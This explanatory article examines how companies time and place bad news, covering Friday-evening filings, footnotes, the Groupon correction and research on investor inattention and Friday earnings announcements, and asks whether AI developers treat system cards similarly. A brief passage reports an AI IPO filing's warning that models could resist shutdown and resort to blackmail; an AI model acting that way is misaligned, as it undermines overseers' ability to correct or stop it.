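# Timing and placement of corporate bad news: what limited attention explains, and whether AI developers do the same

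## What are timing and placement of bad news?

The timing of bad news is the day and hour a company publishes it. Its placement is the document it appears in and its position within that document. Investors and journalists have long complained that companies use both to keep bad news quiet. They say companies publish it late on a Friday, after the stock exchange has closed, or on a day when many others report, and put it in a footnote or far down a long filing. This could work because people have limited attention. They cannot process all public information at once, so they miss some of it or use it late. AI developers publish reports on the risks and failures of their own models, which raises the question of whether they do the same.

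One well-documented case is Groupon, a seller of online discount vouchers that went public in November 2011. It announced its first quarterly results as a public company on 8 February 2012, then corrected them in a press release issued after the market closed on Friday 30 March (Groupon, 2012). Fourth-quarter revenue was $14.3 million lower than announced and net income $22.6 million lower, mainly because buyers of its more expensive vouchers asked for refunds more often than the company had allowed for. The headline ended "Confirms First Quarter Guidance". The company waited until the sixth paragraph to disclose a "material weakness" in its internal controls, meaning a flaw in its accounting procedures serious enough to let a significant error through.

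People still noticed the news, and Groupon's shares fell. Barr and McBride of Reuters, in *Groupon revises 4th quarter results, shares fall*, reported a drop of 6.1%, from $18.38 at the close to $17.25 in after-hours trading. Simmons (2014), in *Ed deHaan*, an article for Stanford's business school about the accounting researcher, put the fall at 9% within an hour.

The date also has an innocent explanation. Groupon filed its annual report, *Form 10-K*, the same day, and ticked the box on the cover for a "non-accelerated filer". Companies in that class normally have 90 days from the end of their financial year to file, and the ninetieth day after 31 December 2011 was Friday 30 March 2012. The filing deadline can therefore account for the Friday. The documents don't show whether Groupon's managers also welcomed the timing.

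### The filings

US companies with publicly traded shares report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets and publishes the companies' filings in a free online database, EDGAR. Groupon filed more than one kind of document that Friday, and the differences between them matter for placement.

An 8-K reports a significant event, in most cases within four business days. Each kind of event has an item number, such as 2.02 for financial results and 1.05 for a material cybersecurity incident. Groupon reported its results on an 8-K in February and replaced them in March with an amended filing, *Form 8-K/A* (2012). The amended filing reprinted the February announcement with new figures, and its top bullet point was still that revenue had grown, by 186% on the year before.

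A 10-K is a company's annual report. It contains audited accounts and follows a fixed order, with risk factors in Item 1A, management's discussion of the results in Item 7, the financial statements in Item 8 and internal controls in Item 9A. The 10-Q is its shorter, unaudited quarterly counterpart. To learn more about the material weakness or how the company estimated refunds, readers of Groupon's press release had to open the 10-K.

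Footnotes to a company's accounts are numbered notes that follow the main tables (the balance sheet, income statement, cash flow statement and a few others), often for dozens of pages. The company uses them to explain how it calculated the figures and to give further detail, such as when it counts a sale as revenue, what it owes and to whom, and which lawsuits it might lose. The notes are part of the audited accounts. If a loss is possible but not yet probable, accounting rules may require the company to describe it in a note without entering any amount in the tables, so a reader who looks only at the tables will not find it.

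Companies also amend their annual reports. They filed 75 amendments between July and September 2026, according to National Law Review's *Red Flags in Amended Annual Reports* (2026). Most fix typing errors or add routine information, but a few are the first public notice of a mistake in the accounts.

The New York exchanges close at 4 p.m. EDGAR, the SEC's filing system, accepts documents until 10 p.m., but most of those that arrive after 5:30 p.m. get the next business day's date, according to the software firm Hudson Labs. Michelle Leder, who reads filings for a living, coined the phrase "Friday night dump" for the 90 minutes between 4 and 5:30 p.m. on Fridays, according to Quartz's *That sound you heard yesterday was companies dumping 41,565 pages*.

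### Four acts that are easy to confuse

People who accuse a company of burying bad news may mean any of four things. Withholding means not publishing the news at all. Delay means publishing it later than the company could have. Strategic timing means choosing a date or hour to change how many people notice. It need not involve delay, since a company can also bring an announcement forward to a day crowded with other news. Placement means where the item appears, and a company can place an item obscurely even when it publishes at a time when people are likely to be paying attention.

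A company can do all four without writing a false sentence, so checking its sentences for accuracy will not reveal whether it has done any of them. Silence leaves no statement to check, although securities law forbids it for many kinds of news and an omission can make a true statement misleading. With the other three, the company eventually publishes the news, and anyone who looks can find it.

Delay can be entirely open. On Monday 9 February 2026 Kyndryl, an information-technology company that IBM had spun off, told investors that its quarterly report would be late because of material weaknesses in its financial reporting. The shares fell 55% before the market opened, according to CNA's *Kyndryl flags weakness in financial reporting procedures, shuffles senior executives*. Kyndryl had chosen about as visible a moment as the week offers. (It also cut its revenue forecast and announced the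 departure of its finance chief that day, so the late report does not explain the whole fall.)

IR Impact's *Friday* (2014), an article in a trade magazine for investor-relations staff, names the usual candidates for a low-attention moment: the hours after trading, Fridays, and days when many other firms report. A filing's date alone is weak evidence that a company chose it to avoid attention. Fortune (2024) reported that Microsoft found on 12 January 2024 that Russian hackers had entered its corporate email, and that it disclosed the breach in a filing on Friday 19 January. An SEC rule then one month old gave companies four business days to report a cybersecurity incident after judging it material. Because Monday 15 January was a public holiday, a company that cautiously counted from the day of discovery would also have set its deadline as Friday 19 January.

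Placement includes the choice of document. Greenberg (2024), a financial journalist who writes about warning signs in company reports, observed that most companies issue a full press release for good news, while some file little more than an 8-K for bad news, which leaves news services with no headline to carry. The Reynolds Center, which trains business journalists, warns them that a company can also put a damaging item in the same 8-K as a routine one, or file a second 8-K a few hours after one that everybody has read.

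A company often combines several of these acts. In May 2018 the security-software maker Symantec placed bad news obscurely and then withheld the details. It mentioned an investigation within its quarterly results, which it published after hours on a Thursday. When analysts asked about the investigation, the company cut short its conference call and cancelled the follow-up calls. Analysts had noticed the item at once, and without details they assumed the worst. The shares fell 33.1% on the Friday, reducing the company's market value by about $6 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Symantec stock dives 33% as mystery investigation has people imagining the worst* (2018).

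### How researchers measure the response

Most research on timing uses earnings announcements, in which listed companies release their quarterly profit. Researchers use them because thousands of companies make them four times a year and each contains a number that can be compared with a forecast. A company must file the announcement on an 8-K, and often releases it before the 10-Q or 10-K for the same period. Hills and Kubic (2025) note that investors react more strongly to the announcement than to the fuller report that follows.

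Whether the news is good or bad depends on what people expected, so even a record profit can be bad news if they expected more. The earnings surprise is the announced profit per share minus the analysts' consensus forecast, usually divided by the share price. If analysts expect $0.50 a share, the company reports $0.40 and the share costs $20, the surprise is −$0.10 / $20, or −0.5%.

The response needs a similar correction, because share prices also move with the market. An abnormal return is a share's return minus the return expected from the market's movement. If a share falls 5% on a day when the market's movement implies a fall of 1%, the abnormal return is −5% − (−1%) = −4%. This is the part of the fall left to be explained by the company's own news.

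An event study applies this subtraction to many announcements. The researcher first estimates how each share normally moves with the market, using a period before the event, often about a year of trading days. The expected return is commonly estimated as a + b × (market return), where b is the share's usual sensitivity to the market and a is its average return when the market is flat. The researcher then computes the abnormal return for each day around the event, adds up the days, and averages the totals over all the companies. A single company's return on a single day is noisy, as Kyndryl's three announcements in one morning show. Averaging over thousands of events cancels most of the noise, provided the noise is unrelated to the choice of date.

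The immediate response to news is the abnormal return in the first day or two. The delayed response, or drift, is any further movement in the same direction over the following weeks. If a share falls 4% at once and another 2% over the next two months, two-thirds of its total response was immediate.

The method depends on accurate announcement times. Groupon's shares rose 3.84% in the regular session on the Friday of its correction, according to the forensic accounting firm Sequence Inc., and fell only after the company had published it. A researcher who knew only the date would record that rise as the market's response to the bad news. The first full trading day after a Friday evening announcement is Monday.

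Even when announcement times are recorded perfectly, an event study measures only the size and speed of a price response. It does not directly measure how many people read the news, and it does not show why the company chose the date. It can also mislead through selection bias, a false effect that arises because the firms that choose a date differ from those that do not. If weak companies report on Fridays more often than strong ones, a difference between Friday and Tuesday price responses may come from the companies rather than the day.

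### The puzzle

In the simplest theory of financial markets, the timing and placement of bad news should not matter. Prices reflect public information as soon as it appears, because anyone who notices a share price that has not yet reacted can profit by trading on it. A few attentive traders are enough to make this happen. A company's loss should therefore lower its share price by the same amount whether the company reports it at 5 p.m. on a Friday or 10 a.m. on a Tuesday, in a footnote or in a headline.

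Press officers and executives act as though the hour of an announcement does matter. A 2004 Slate article attributed this partly to instinct, since people who work in publicity want good news to get more attention than bad news. It also pointed to short horizons, since the managers of a struggling company will take a few days' reprieve even if the share price reflects the news later.

DeHaan gave Simmons a different answer, that "managers care about a lot of other things, too". They care about their own reputation and about how business partners and possible recruits see the firm. Fewer newspaper articles about bad news help with both, even if the share price adjusts within seconds. Moving an announcement is also easy, so a manager who is only half convinced that it works may still try it.

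Companies may avoid trading hours for reasons other than hiding bad news. A release after the close gives people time to read it before they trade. In October 2012 a financial printer mistakenly filed a disappointing quarterly report from Google in the middle of the trading day, and the company lost $22 billion of market value within minutes, before trading stopped. By 2011 companies made 2% of earnings announcements during trading hours, down from 22% in 2000. Audit Analytics' *TGIF* reports that in 2013, 64% of the companies that withdrew earlier accounts as unreliable disclosed this after 4 p.m. That share is high, but late afternoon had become a normal time to publish, and Audit Analytics saw nothing wrong with disclosing at that hour.

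Fear of lawsuits can instead discourage companies from holding bad news until after trading hours. An article from the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business on research by the accounting scholar Hopkins includes advice against waiting for companies that want to avoid litigation, because unrelated bad economic news may arrive during the next full day of trading and deepen the fall in the share price.

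The puzzle therefore has two possible explanations, which may both be true. Prices may adjust slowly to some news because investors are inattentive, or executives may be trying to influence audiences other than the stock market. Event studies can test whether prices adjust slowly. To measure the attention of other audiences, researchers need counts of articles, downloads and searches.

### System cards

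AI developers address such a mixed audience in system cards, which some developers call model cards. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. It contains both favourable and unfavourable findings, from scores on standard tests to evidence that the model can help an attacker or has misbehaved during testing.

Customers read system cards to decide whether to build on a model, journalists read them for news, and researchers and regulators read them for evidence of danger. Investors increasingly want the same information. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed for its initial public offering (IPO) in October 2026, it gave 93 of the filing's 335 pages to risks. It warned that models could "resist shutdown" and resort to "blackmail", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. *Anthropic's IPO outlines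 AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios, gives the length of the risk section as 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's equivalent filing.

Readers disagreed about how openly Anthropic had described the danger. Mills called the warnings the wildest in the history of such filings. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and thought Anthropic had played the danger down. Some critics also accused the company of hiding its third-quarter results by leaving out full figures. Zvi rejected that charge because the quarter had ended 26 days earlier, too recently for Anthropic to prepare full accounts to the standard of such a filing. He expected the results in the next amendment.

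## How could inattention make the date of an announcement matter?

The argument that timing should not matter relies on a few attentive traders moving a share price all the way to its new value. In DellaVigna and Pollet's model, from *Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements* (2008), those traders move the price only part of the way, because trading enough to close the gap would be risky. If the model is right, the share price on the day of bad news depends partly on how many investors are paying attention, so a manager who knows this has a reason to care about the date.

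### What happens to the price

The model contains one share and one safe asset that pays interest at rate R each quarter. At the end of the quarter the share pays a dividend of

D = δ + s + ε

where δ is the average dividend, s is the news in the company's announcement, and ε is the part that nobody can know until the money arrives. Both s and ε are zero on average. If s = −$10, the announcement implies a dividend $10 below the average.

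A fraction μ of investors are distracted and miss s, so they go on expecting a dividend of δ. The others expect δ + s. Each investor then decides how many shares to hold:

holding = (expected payoff − (1 + R) × price) / (γ × variance of the payoff)

The payoff is the dividend plus next quarter's share price, and γ measures how strongly investors dislike risk. After bad news, the attentive investors think the share is too expensive and sell to the distracted ones. They limit how much they sell because each additional share they sell short will lose them money if ε turns out well.

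The price settles where the holdings add up to the number of shares in existence. It is then a weighted average of what the two groups expect, minus a discount for risk. The distracted group's weight is b (no relation to the b in the event-study formula above), and b rises with μ. It is zero if everyone is attentive and one if nobody is. In between, b is smaller than μ, because people who don't know s face more uncertainty and take smaller positions:

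b = kμ / (k + σ²(1 − μ))

Here σ² is the variance of s, and k is the variance that remains for an investor who already knows s. If σ² and k are equal, 57% of investors must be distracted for b to reach 0.4, and 75% for it to reach 0.6.

The table gives the price response to news worth −$10. A quarter's interest is small, so the example sets R to zero.

| | Response per dollar of news | b = 0.4 | b = 0.6 |
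|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate response | (1 − b)/(1 + R) | −$6 | −$4 |
| Delayed response | b | −$4 | −$6 |
| Total | 1/(1 + R) | −$10 | −$10 |

The delayed response comes a quarter later, so it has to be divided by 1 + R before the two parts are added, and b then cancels out. Distraction therefore changes when the price falls but not the total fall. The two values of b in the table match DellaVigna and Pollet's estimates that 60% of the total response is delayed after Friday announcements and 40% after announcements on other weekdays. Since b is always below μ, they read these percentages as minimums for the share of investors who were distracted.

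The delay ends when the company pays the dividend. Everyone can then see what the company earned, so in the model it makes no difference whether distracted investors read the announcement late or not at all.

The size of b in real markets is open to dispute. In *Market (In)Attention and the Strategic Scheduling and Timing of Earnings Announcements*, deHaan, Shevlin and Thornock (2015) point out that computer programs do most of the trading and are unlikely to be distracted by an approaching weekend. If these programs can absorb enough risk, b is close to zero on every day of the week and the date has almost no effect on the price.

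### The manager's choice

In the model, the manager sees s before picking the day, which is realistic for most companies. DeHaan and colleagues cite surveys showing that most firms have closed their books within ten days of the quarter's end. In their own data, 88% of announcement dates were set after the quarter had ended, and the median company set its date 14 days ahead.

The date of an announcement does not matter to a manager who cares only about the long-run price, because the total response is the same whether or not investors are paying attention that day. It does matter to a manager who cares about today's price. Even a manager who is not about to sell shares can have good reason to care, because a sudden fall is more likely than a slow fall of the same size to bring bad press, a halt in trading and a lawsuit from shareholders.

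One might expect this manager to save every piece of bad news for a distracted day. The model gives a stricter rule, because of the discount for risk. On a distracted day more of the people holding the share are ignorant of s. They face extra uncertainty and will hold the share only at a lower price. The expressions in the paper's appendix imply that the discount equals γ(k + σ²b), so it grows with b. Putting this into the price gives

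price today = constant + [s − b(s + γσ²)] / (1 + R)

A larger b raises today's price only if the term in round brackets is negative. The manager therefore chooses the distracted day when

s ≤ −γσ²

that is, when the news is at or below minus the variance of the news times investors' risk aversion.

Suppose the standard deviation of the news is $10, so that σ² is 100, and γ is 0.03. The threshold is then −$3. A manager with news worth −$10 can announce it on an ordinary day with b = 0.4 or a distracted day with b = 0.6. The distracted day keeps a further 0.2 × $10 = $2 of the bad news out of today's price but adds 0.2 × $3 = $0.60 to the discount, so the price is $1.40 higher than on the ordinary day. If the news is worth only −$2, the distracted day keeps out $0.40 but still adds $0.60 to the discount, so the manager does better to announce mildly bad news on the ordinary day.

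The discount also explains why companies that fix their calendar long in advance avoid Fridays. They don't yet know s and expect it to be zero, so on a distracted day they would incur the discount and hide nothing on average. DellaVigna and Pollet offer this as a reason why only 5.7% of the announcements in their sample fell on a Friday. The companies that still announce on Fridays would include those that chose Friday after seeing a bad number, which makes the average Friday announcement worse than the average on other days.

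### If Friday means bad news

One objection to the model is that distracted investors expect the average dividend whatever the day, even though managers announce their worst news on days when investors are distracted. With the numbers above, news at or below −$3 is worth about −$10 on average. An investor who knew only that the company was reporting on a Friday should therefore expect the dividend to be about $10 below normal.

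If investors reasoned like this, no manager would gain by announcing bad news on a Friday. A manager with news worth −$4 would find that inattentive investors assumed something much worse, and would move the announcement to an ordinary day. The average Friday announcement would then be worse still, so the manager with the next mildest news would move too, and so on.

Economists call this kind of process unravelling, and two papers from 1981 set out the logic. Both are about whether a seller can gain by keeping quiet about quality. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box and may say as little as he likes, but may not lie. Buyers who see no label should conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have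 gained by writing "at least three". By the same reasoning, they should read "at least six" as exactly six, so the seller can't do better than to state the true number. This holds even for a monopolist who will never see his customers again.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same conclusion about a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but cannot misstate them. The buyer can tell when something is missing and assumes it is unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything.

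A listed company must report its quarterly profit, but for an investor who misses the announcement, a Friday release is much like an unlabelled box. The comparison is imperfect because attentive investors have read the number and don't need to interpret the date, while the distracted investors who could learn from the date are the least likely to notice it. But companies usually publish the date days or weeks beforehand, when those distracted investors may be paying attention.

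Some investors do seem to infer bad news from a Friday date. deHaan and colleagues found that when a company schedules its announcement for a Friday, its shares fall by 0.28% relative to the market over the three days around the scheduling. The company therefore reveals in advance some of the bad news it might have hoped to soften. They found no clear fall when companies scheduled announcements after hours or on crowded days, so investors appear to read little into those choices when the schedule comes out.

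### Where unravelling breaks down

Unravelling requires statements to be honest, cost nothing to make and be easy to check. Buyers must also know that the seller has the information, and must ask themselves why the seller hasn't shared it. Limited attention makes buyers less likely to ask that question.

A limit on attention misleads people only if it affects their suspicion as well as their reading. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only k facts from a longer list. The salesman reports the k most favourable facts, but the buyer is not misled, because he knows why he is hearing them and assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst of them. Similarly, a reader who can absorb only a page of a long document is not misled if he is suspicious enough about the rest.

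*Disclosure to an Audience with Limited Attention* (Hirshleifer, Lim and Teoh, 2004) presents a model in which inattention makes the date of an announcement matter. Some of the audience overlook information that the seller discloses. Some don't consider what the seller's silence implies, and keep the opinion they started with. If people don't think about silence, a seller can withhold bad news and be taken for average. But if people overlook disclosures, admitting bad news does less harm, so the seller has less reason to hide it.

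Grossman's apple example can show the size of the effect. Suppose a box is equally likely to hold any number of apples from 0 to 100, averaging 50, and the price reflects the average of what buyers expect. A quarter of buyers infer nothing from a missing label and assume 50 apples, while the rest are suspicious and correctly work out the average for unlabelled boxes. Sellers with fewer than 20 apples then leave the label off, because the suspicious buyers expect about 10 apples in an unlabelled box and the unsuspecting ones expect 50, which gives a price equivalent to nearly 20. If a tenth of buyers also overlook labels that are present and assume 50 apples, only sellers with fewer than 15 leave the label off. If a quarter of buyers overlook labels, every seller labels the box again.

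In Hirshleifer and colleagues' model, some bad news stays hidden and the audience is too optimistic on average, because the model assumes that people notice a disclosure more readily than its absence. Inattention alone would not produce this result. To support the assumption, they cite psychological research and the American market for salad dressing. Before a 1990s law made fat labels compulsory, mostly low-fat brands printed the figure. Once every bottle carried it, the fattier dressings lost market share. Fully attentive and suspicious shoppers would already have guessed that the unlabeled dressings were high in fat.

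Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found similar evidence in an experiment where people played a simple game in which a sender could disclose or withhold private information. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and their beliefs about how receivers would respond were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, at least when they had no repeated feedback. The result is therefore harder to apply to the stock market, where professional investors see thousands of announcements a year and have many chances to learn what a Friday date tends to mean.

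Unravelling can also stop without anyone being careless. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* analyses a seller whose product tests sometimes give no clear result. A seller with a bad result can then stay quiet and pass for one with nothing to report. Buyers know this happens but can't tell the two apart, so they mark the silent seller down by less than the bad result deserves. The same reasoning applies to dates. If some companies report on a Friday only because the chief executive was travelling on Thursday, investors can't be sure that a company reporting on a Friday is hiding a loss.

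Share prices can distinguish the two explanations. *The Dog that Did Not Bark*, a paper on companies that decline to issue profit forecasts, points out that investors in the fully rational models price silence correctly on average, so silence doesn't predict later returns. If investors misunderstand silence, the price starts too high and later returns are predictably poor. The same test applies to a quiet date. Prices should drift predictably after the announcement if investors were inattentive, but not if the date only provided cover.

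### Three conditions for hiding news

deHaan and colleagues turned these arguments into three conditions that must all hold if managers are to hide bad earnings news by choosing the date.

Companies can hide bad news by moving an announcement only if date changes are fairly common. If a firm has reported on Tuesday mornings for ten years and moves to a Friday evening, the move itself attracts attention. Frequent harmless changes provide what deHaan and colleagues call "camouflage". They found that 81.6% of firms change the weekday of their announcement at least once within a year, mostly, they think, for administrative reasons. IBM, for example, reports on the fifteenth or sixteenth working day of the quarter but generally moves the date if that would be a Monday, a Friday or a holiday. Investors may not find it worthwhile to investigate every change, even if they know that a few are meant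 to hide bad news. Hiding could therefore keep working quarter after quarter even if investors are sensible.

Attention must also fall at times that managers can predict, because a lull nobody foresaw is no use to someone setting a date two weeks ahead. Crowded days are fairly easy to predict, since the busiest weeks for earnings come at the same points in the calendar every year. Other large news, such as a war or a bank failure, mostly can't be predicted.

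Finally, the news companies release in those lulls must be worse than their news at other times. The other two conditions show only that managers have an opportunity, while this one helps show whether they take it. It can't establish their motives, which deHaan and colleagues describe as unobservable. They found that news was worse on Fridays but did not find that attention was lower, and concluded that managers either wrongly expect less attention on Fridays or choose them for some other reason.

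## Do share prices react less to news released on a Friday?

On average they do, at least in the United States, but the day itself may not be the reason. DellaVigna and Pollet found that share prices moved less at first when a company announced its profit on a Friday and then caught up over the following months, as their model of distracted investors predicts. Later researchers found that companies that announce on Fridays also get a weak response when they announce on other weekdays.

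### The original comparison

DellaVigna and Pollet first had to establish when companies announced their results. Commercial databases sometimes recorded the day the Wall Street Journal printed the results instead of the day the company released them, and an error of one day can make a Thursday announcement look like a Friday one. They checked 2,487 announcements against the newswires and found too many errors before 1995, so they dropped the earlier years. This left 143,583 US announcements from January 1995 to June 2006, of which 8,166 fell on a Friday.

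They sorted the announcements into eleven groups by earnings surprise: five for profits below the forecast, one for profits that matched it, and five for profits above it. They measured abnormal returns over two periods. The immediate response runs from the close of trading on the day before the announcement to the close on the day after. The delayed response runs from the second trading day after the announcement to the 75th, about three and a half months later.

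Their main measure is the gap between the returns after very good news and after very bad news. The gap is wide if prices react strongly to news, and there is no gap if investors ignore it. Anything that moves the shares of all Friday announcers by the same amount does not affect the gap.

The table shows average abnormal returns for the two best and two worst groups, calculated from DellaVigna and Pollet's estimates without controls. The totals are not exact sums because returns compound.

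| | Immediate response | Delayed response | Total response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good news, other weekdays | +2.48% | +3.18% | +5.99% |
| Good news, Friday | +1.80% | +4.03% | +6.08% |
| Bad news, other weekdays | −3.34% | −1.16% | −4.47% |
| Bad news, Friday | −3.10% | −3.36% | −6.51% |
| Gap, other weekdays | 5.82 points | 4.34 points | 10.46 points |
| Gap, Friday | 4.90 points | 7.39 points | 12.59 points |

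The immediate gap is about 15% smaller on Fridays than on other days, and the delayed gap is 70% larger. The delayed part makes up 59% of the total on Fridays and 41% on other days. DellaVigna and Pollet found similar results when they used all the announcements, not only the extreme ones. The immediate response to each step up from one group to the next was then 17% smaller on Fridays, and the delayed response was 56% larger.

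### The totals do not match

In DellaVigna and Pollet's model, distraction delays part of the response without changing the total, but their estimates show a larger total response on Fridays. For example, if news worth $10 moves the price by $6 at once and $4 later on an ordinary day, an immediate response that is 15% smaller on a Friday and a delayed response that is 70% larger would move it by $5.10 and then $6.80, a total of $11.90. In the table, the total gap is 20% larger on Fridays.

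They acknowledge this, describing the total response to Friday news as "somewhat larger". In an earlier version of the paper, *Investor Inattention, Firm Reaction, and Friday Earnings Announcements* (DellaVigna and Pollet, 2005), which used data to June 2004, they described the totals as similar and the delayed response as 60% larger on Fridays. In the final version, they account for the difference in totals by dividing the delayed response by the total for the same kind of day, which gives the 60% and 40% figures.

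Dividing by the total response makes Fridays comparable with other days, but it doesn't explain why the total is larger on Fridays, and the larger total raises the Friday percentage. If the total had stayed at $10, an immediate response of $5.10 would have left $4.90, or 49%, for later. For the delayed share to rise from 40% to 60% of an unchanged total, the immediate response would have to fall by a third, about twice the fall they found.

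The excess comes entirely from bad news. After good news, the estimates fit the model well, since prices rose more slowly after Friday announcements but eventually rose by almost the same amount. After bad news, the immediate fall was only 0.24 percentage points smaller on Fridays, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By the 75th trading day, shares with bad news on a Friday had lost about two percentage points more than shares with bad news on other weekdays.

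Inattention alone can't make the final loss larger. The news that companies released on Fridays may have been worse than the earnings surprise showed, or the companies may have been getting weaker in other ways. In the worst group, Friday surprises were also more extreme, averaging −5.2% of the share price, compared with −4.5% on other days. That could explain the larger loss, so DellaVigna and Pollet matched each extreme Friday announcement with up to five others from the same month with even larger surprises. The extra drift after Friday announcements remained.

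The mismatch also depends somewhat on how the announcements are grouped. With ten groups, which put less extreme announcements among the worst news, the total gap was only 1.2 points larger on Fridays, a difference that could be due to chance. The delayed share was still higher on Fridays, at 59% compared with 44% on other days.

For a manager who wants to soften the first reaction to a bad quarter, 0.24 points is very little. Some of the bad news may also affect the price early, since deHaan and colleagues found that shares fall when investors learn that an announcement is coming on a Friday. But DellaVigna and Pollet checked for such early falls and found that, for similar surprises, returns in the 30 days before the announcement were much the same for Fridays and other days.

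### Drift, profits and trading volume

DellaVigna and Pollet found little extra drift in the first ten trading days after a Friday announcement, and it became clear only after about 30. This delay is odd if investors were just distracted by the weekend, because they could have read the announcement on Monday. DellaVigna and Pollet suggest that people don't realise they have missed an announcement until later news makes them look at the company again.

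An investor who knew about the pattern could in theory have profited from it. DellaVigna and Pollet constructed a strategy that each month bought shares in companies that had announced very good news on a Friday in the previous month and sold short those that had announced very bad news. It took the opposite positions in companies that had announced on other days. The strategy earned 3.84% a month after adjusting for market movements.

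They thought this figure "seems implausibly large" and noted that they could not rule out a true return of 1.8% a month. The Friday half of the strategy held only 15 shares in an average month, so a few companies could have had a large effect on the result. The Friday half did outperform the other half in 10 of the 12 calendar years. When the strategy also included companies that had announced two months earlier, its return fell to 2.14% a month.

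Trading volume provides another test, since investors who miss an announcement can't trade on it. When companies made announcements on other weekdays, volume was about 54% above normal that day and the next. The increase was about 11 percentage points smaller for Friday announcements. When DellaVigna and Pollet compared each company only with itself, the gap shrank to 4.4 points, or 8% of the usual increase, which is the figure they report in their summary.

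Much of the original difference in volume therefore came from differences between the companies. When the researchers also adjusted for market-wide trading, the remaining shortfall was 1.7 points and no longer statistically significant. They replied that distracted investors would trade less in every share around a weekend, so market-wide volume should fall too. That is possible, but an ordinary lull in trading would also lower market-wide volume.

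Louis and Sun (2010), in *Investor inattention and the market reaction to merger announcements*, found a similar pattern in mergers, which one might expect to hold investors' attention on any day of the week. They studied stock swaps, in which the buyer pays with its own shares. When buyers announced these deals on a Friday, trading in their shares increased less and the price moved less than after announcements on other days.

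### The company or the day?

Selection bias could affect all these comparisons. A numerical example shows how it could produce a Friday effect even if investors were equally attentive all week.

Suppose two companies release news worth $10 a share. Many analysts follow Company A, and its price moves by $7 at once and $3 later. Few analysts follow Company B, and its price moves by $5 at once and $5 later. These reactions are the same on every day of the week. Each company makes 20 announcements between Monday and Thursday, and B makes four more on Fridays.

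From Monday to Thursday, the average immediate response is

(20 × $7 + 20 × $5) / 40 = $6

On Fridays it is $5, because only B announces then. A researcher who pooled the two companies would find a 17% weaker immediate response and a 25% stronger delayed response ($5 compared with $4) on Fridays, even though the day doesn't affect how either company's share price responds.

In the 2005 version of their paper, DellaVigna and Pollet argued that differences between companies were unlikely to produce both a weaker immediate response and a stronger delayed response to Friday news. The example produces both because investors are always slow to act on B's news. Differences between companies can also make the total response larger on Fridays, which inattention cannot do in their model.

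Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko (2016), in *Are Friday announcements special?*, designed a test for this problem. A simple comparison showed a weaker response on Fridays to all five kinds of announcement they examined, which were earnings, mergers, dividend changes, share repurchases and new share issues by companies already listed. They then separated companies that had made at least one Friday announcement during the sample period from those that had made none, and compared the responses to the two groups' Monday-to-Thursday announcements.

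The Friday announcers also got a weaker response on other days, for all five kinds of announcement. If Friday caused the weak response, the two groups would have got the same response on those days. Vedrashko's summary of the research, *Are Friday Announcements Special?*, compares this step to giving everyone in a medical trial a placebo. If the two groups respond differently to the placebo, they were different to begin with. In the example, B's response is $2 weaker than A's from Monday to Thursday.

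Researchers can correct for this by leaving out the companies that never announce on Fridays and comparing how prices respond to the remaining companies' news on Fridays and on other days. In the example, B's response is the same on Fridays as on other days. Michaely and colleagues likewise found that the response to Friday announcers' news was no different on Fridays than on other weekdays. Unlike adding controls for size or analyst coverage, this method works without knowing which characteristic of these companies causes the weak response.

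Their result covers mergers as well as earnings, so it also weakens Louis and Sun's evidence. A small Friday effect could still have gone unnoticed, because leaving out most companies makes the estimate less precise.

### How far do the original controls answer this?

DellaVigna and Pollet controlled for the year, the month, the company's size and how much its earnings surprises usually varied, because differences between companies might explain their result. Their findings changed little, but differences they didn't measure could still contribute to the result.

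They also repeated the analysis on companies that had made between 10% and 90% of their announcements on Fridays. This restriction, which is similar to the correction Michaely and colleagues later used, left 27,130 announcements, 5,896 of them on a Friday. Compared with the full sample, the delayed share of the response was similar, but the immediate response weakened less on Fridays and the extra drift was larger. They mentioned these results in footnotes and gave no figures.

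Some of the weaker immediate response to Friday news goes away when the companies compared are more alike, as Michaely and colleagues would expect. The delayed drift remains, so the controls answer the objection better for the delayed response than for the immediate one. DellaVigna and Pollet would have answered it more convincingly by comparing each company's price response only with its own on other days, as they did for trading volume.

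Michaely had already presented that comparison at a seminar in Rotterdam. According to the abstract published by the Tinbergen Institute (2013), the Friday effect for earnings announcements disappeared when he and his co-authors compared each company with itself. The effect came only from announcements after trading hours on a Friday. They found no difference in response when they matched these with other evening announcements by companies of similar size, analyst coverage and institutional ownership.

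A student thesis reached much the same conclusion with newer data. In *Friday evening earnings news travel slowly*, Fortunato repeated DellaVigna and Pollet's analysis on 178,981 announcements from January 1995 to September 2014. For the years from 1999, he also adjusted the dates of after-hours announcements so that the immediate response included the first trading session in which investors could react. The weaker response again appeared only after Friday-evening announcements, and he attributed most of it to differences between companies. In the Portuguese version of his abstract, but not in the English one, he adds that these differences did not explain the weaker immediate response to bad news.

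Friday evening may therefore still be worth considering separately. *Further evidence on the strategic timing of earnings news* (Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko, 2016) found that companies released their worst earnings news then.

### Do people pay less attention on Fridays?

Prices and trading volume show attention only indirectly. Liu and Peng (2015), in *Investor Attention*, measured it by counting Google searches for companies' stock-market symbols, such as AAPL for Apple. They studied 1,316 US companies from 2004 to 2013 and left out symbols with an everyday meaning, such as Gap's GPS. For each day they calculated

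abnormal attention = (searches that day − usual searches) / usual searches

where usual searches are the daily average over roughly the previous year, excluding the latest month. A value of 30% means that people searched for the symbol 30% more than usual.

Attention was 1.57% above its usual level on Fridays, compared with an average of 4.16% above it from Monday to Thursday. All five weekdays were above the usual level because that level includes weekends, when people search less. On days when a company announced earnings, attention was 5.41% above the usual level on Fridays and 9.14% above it on other weekdays.

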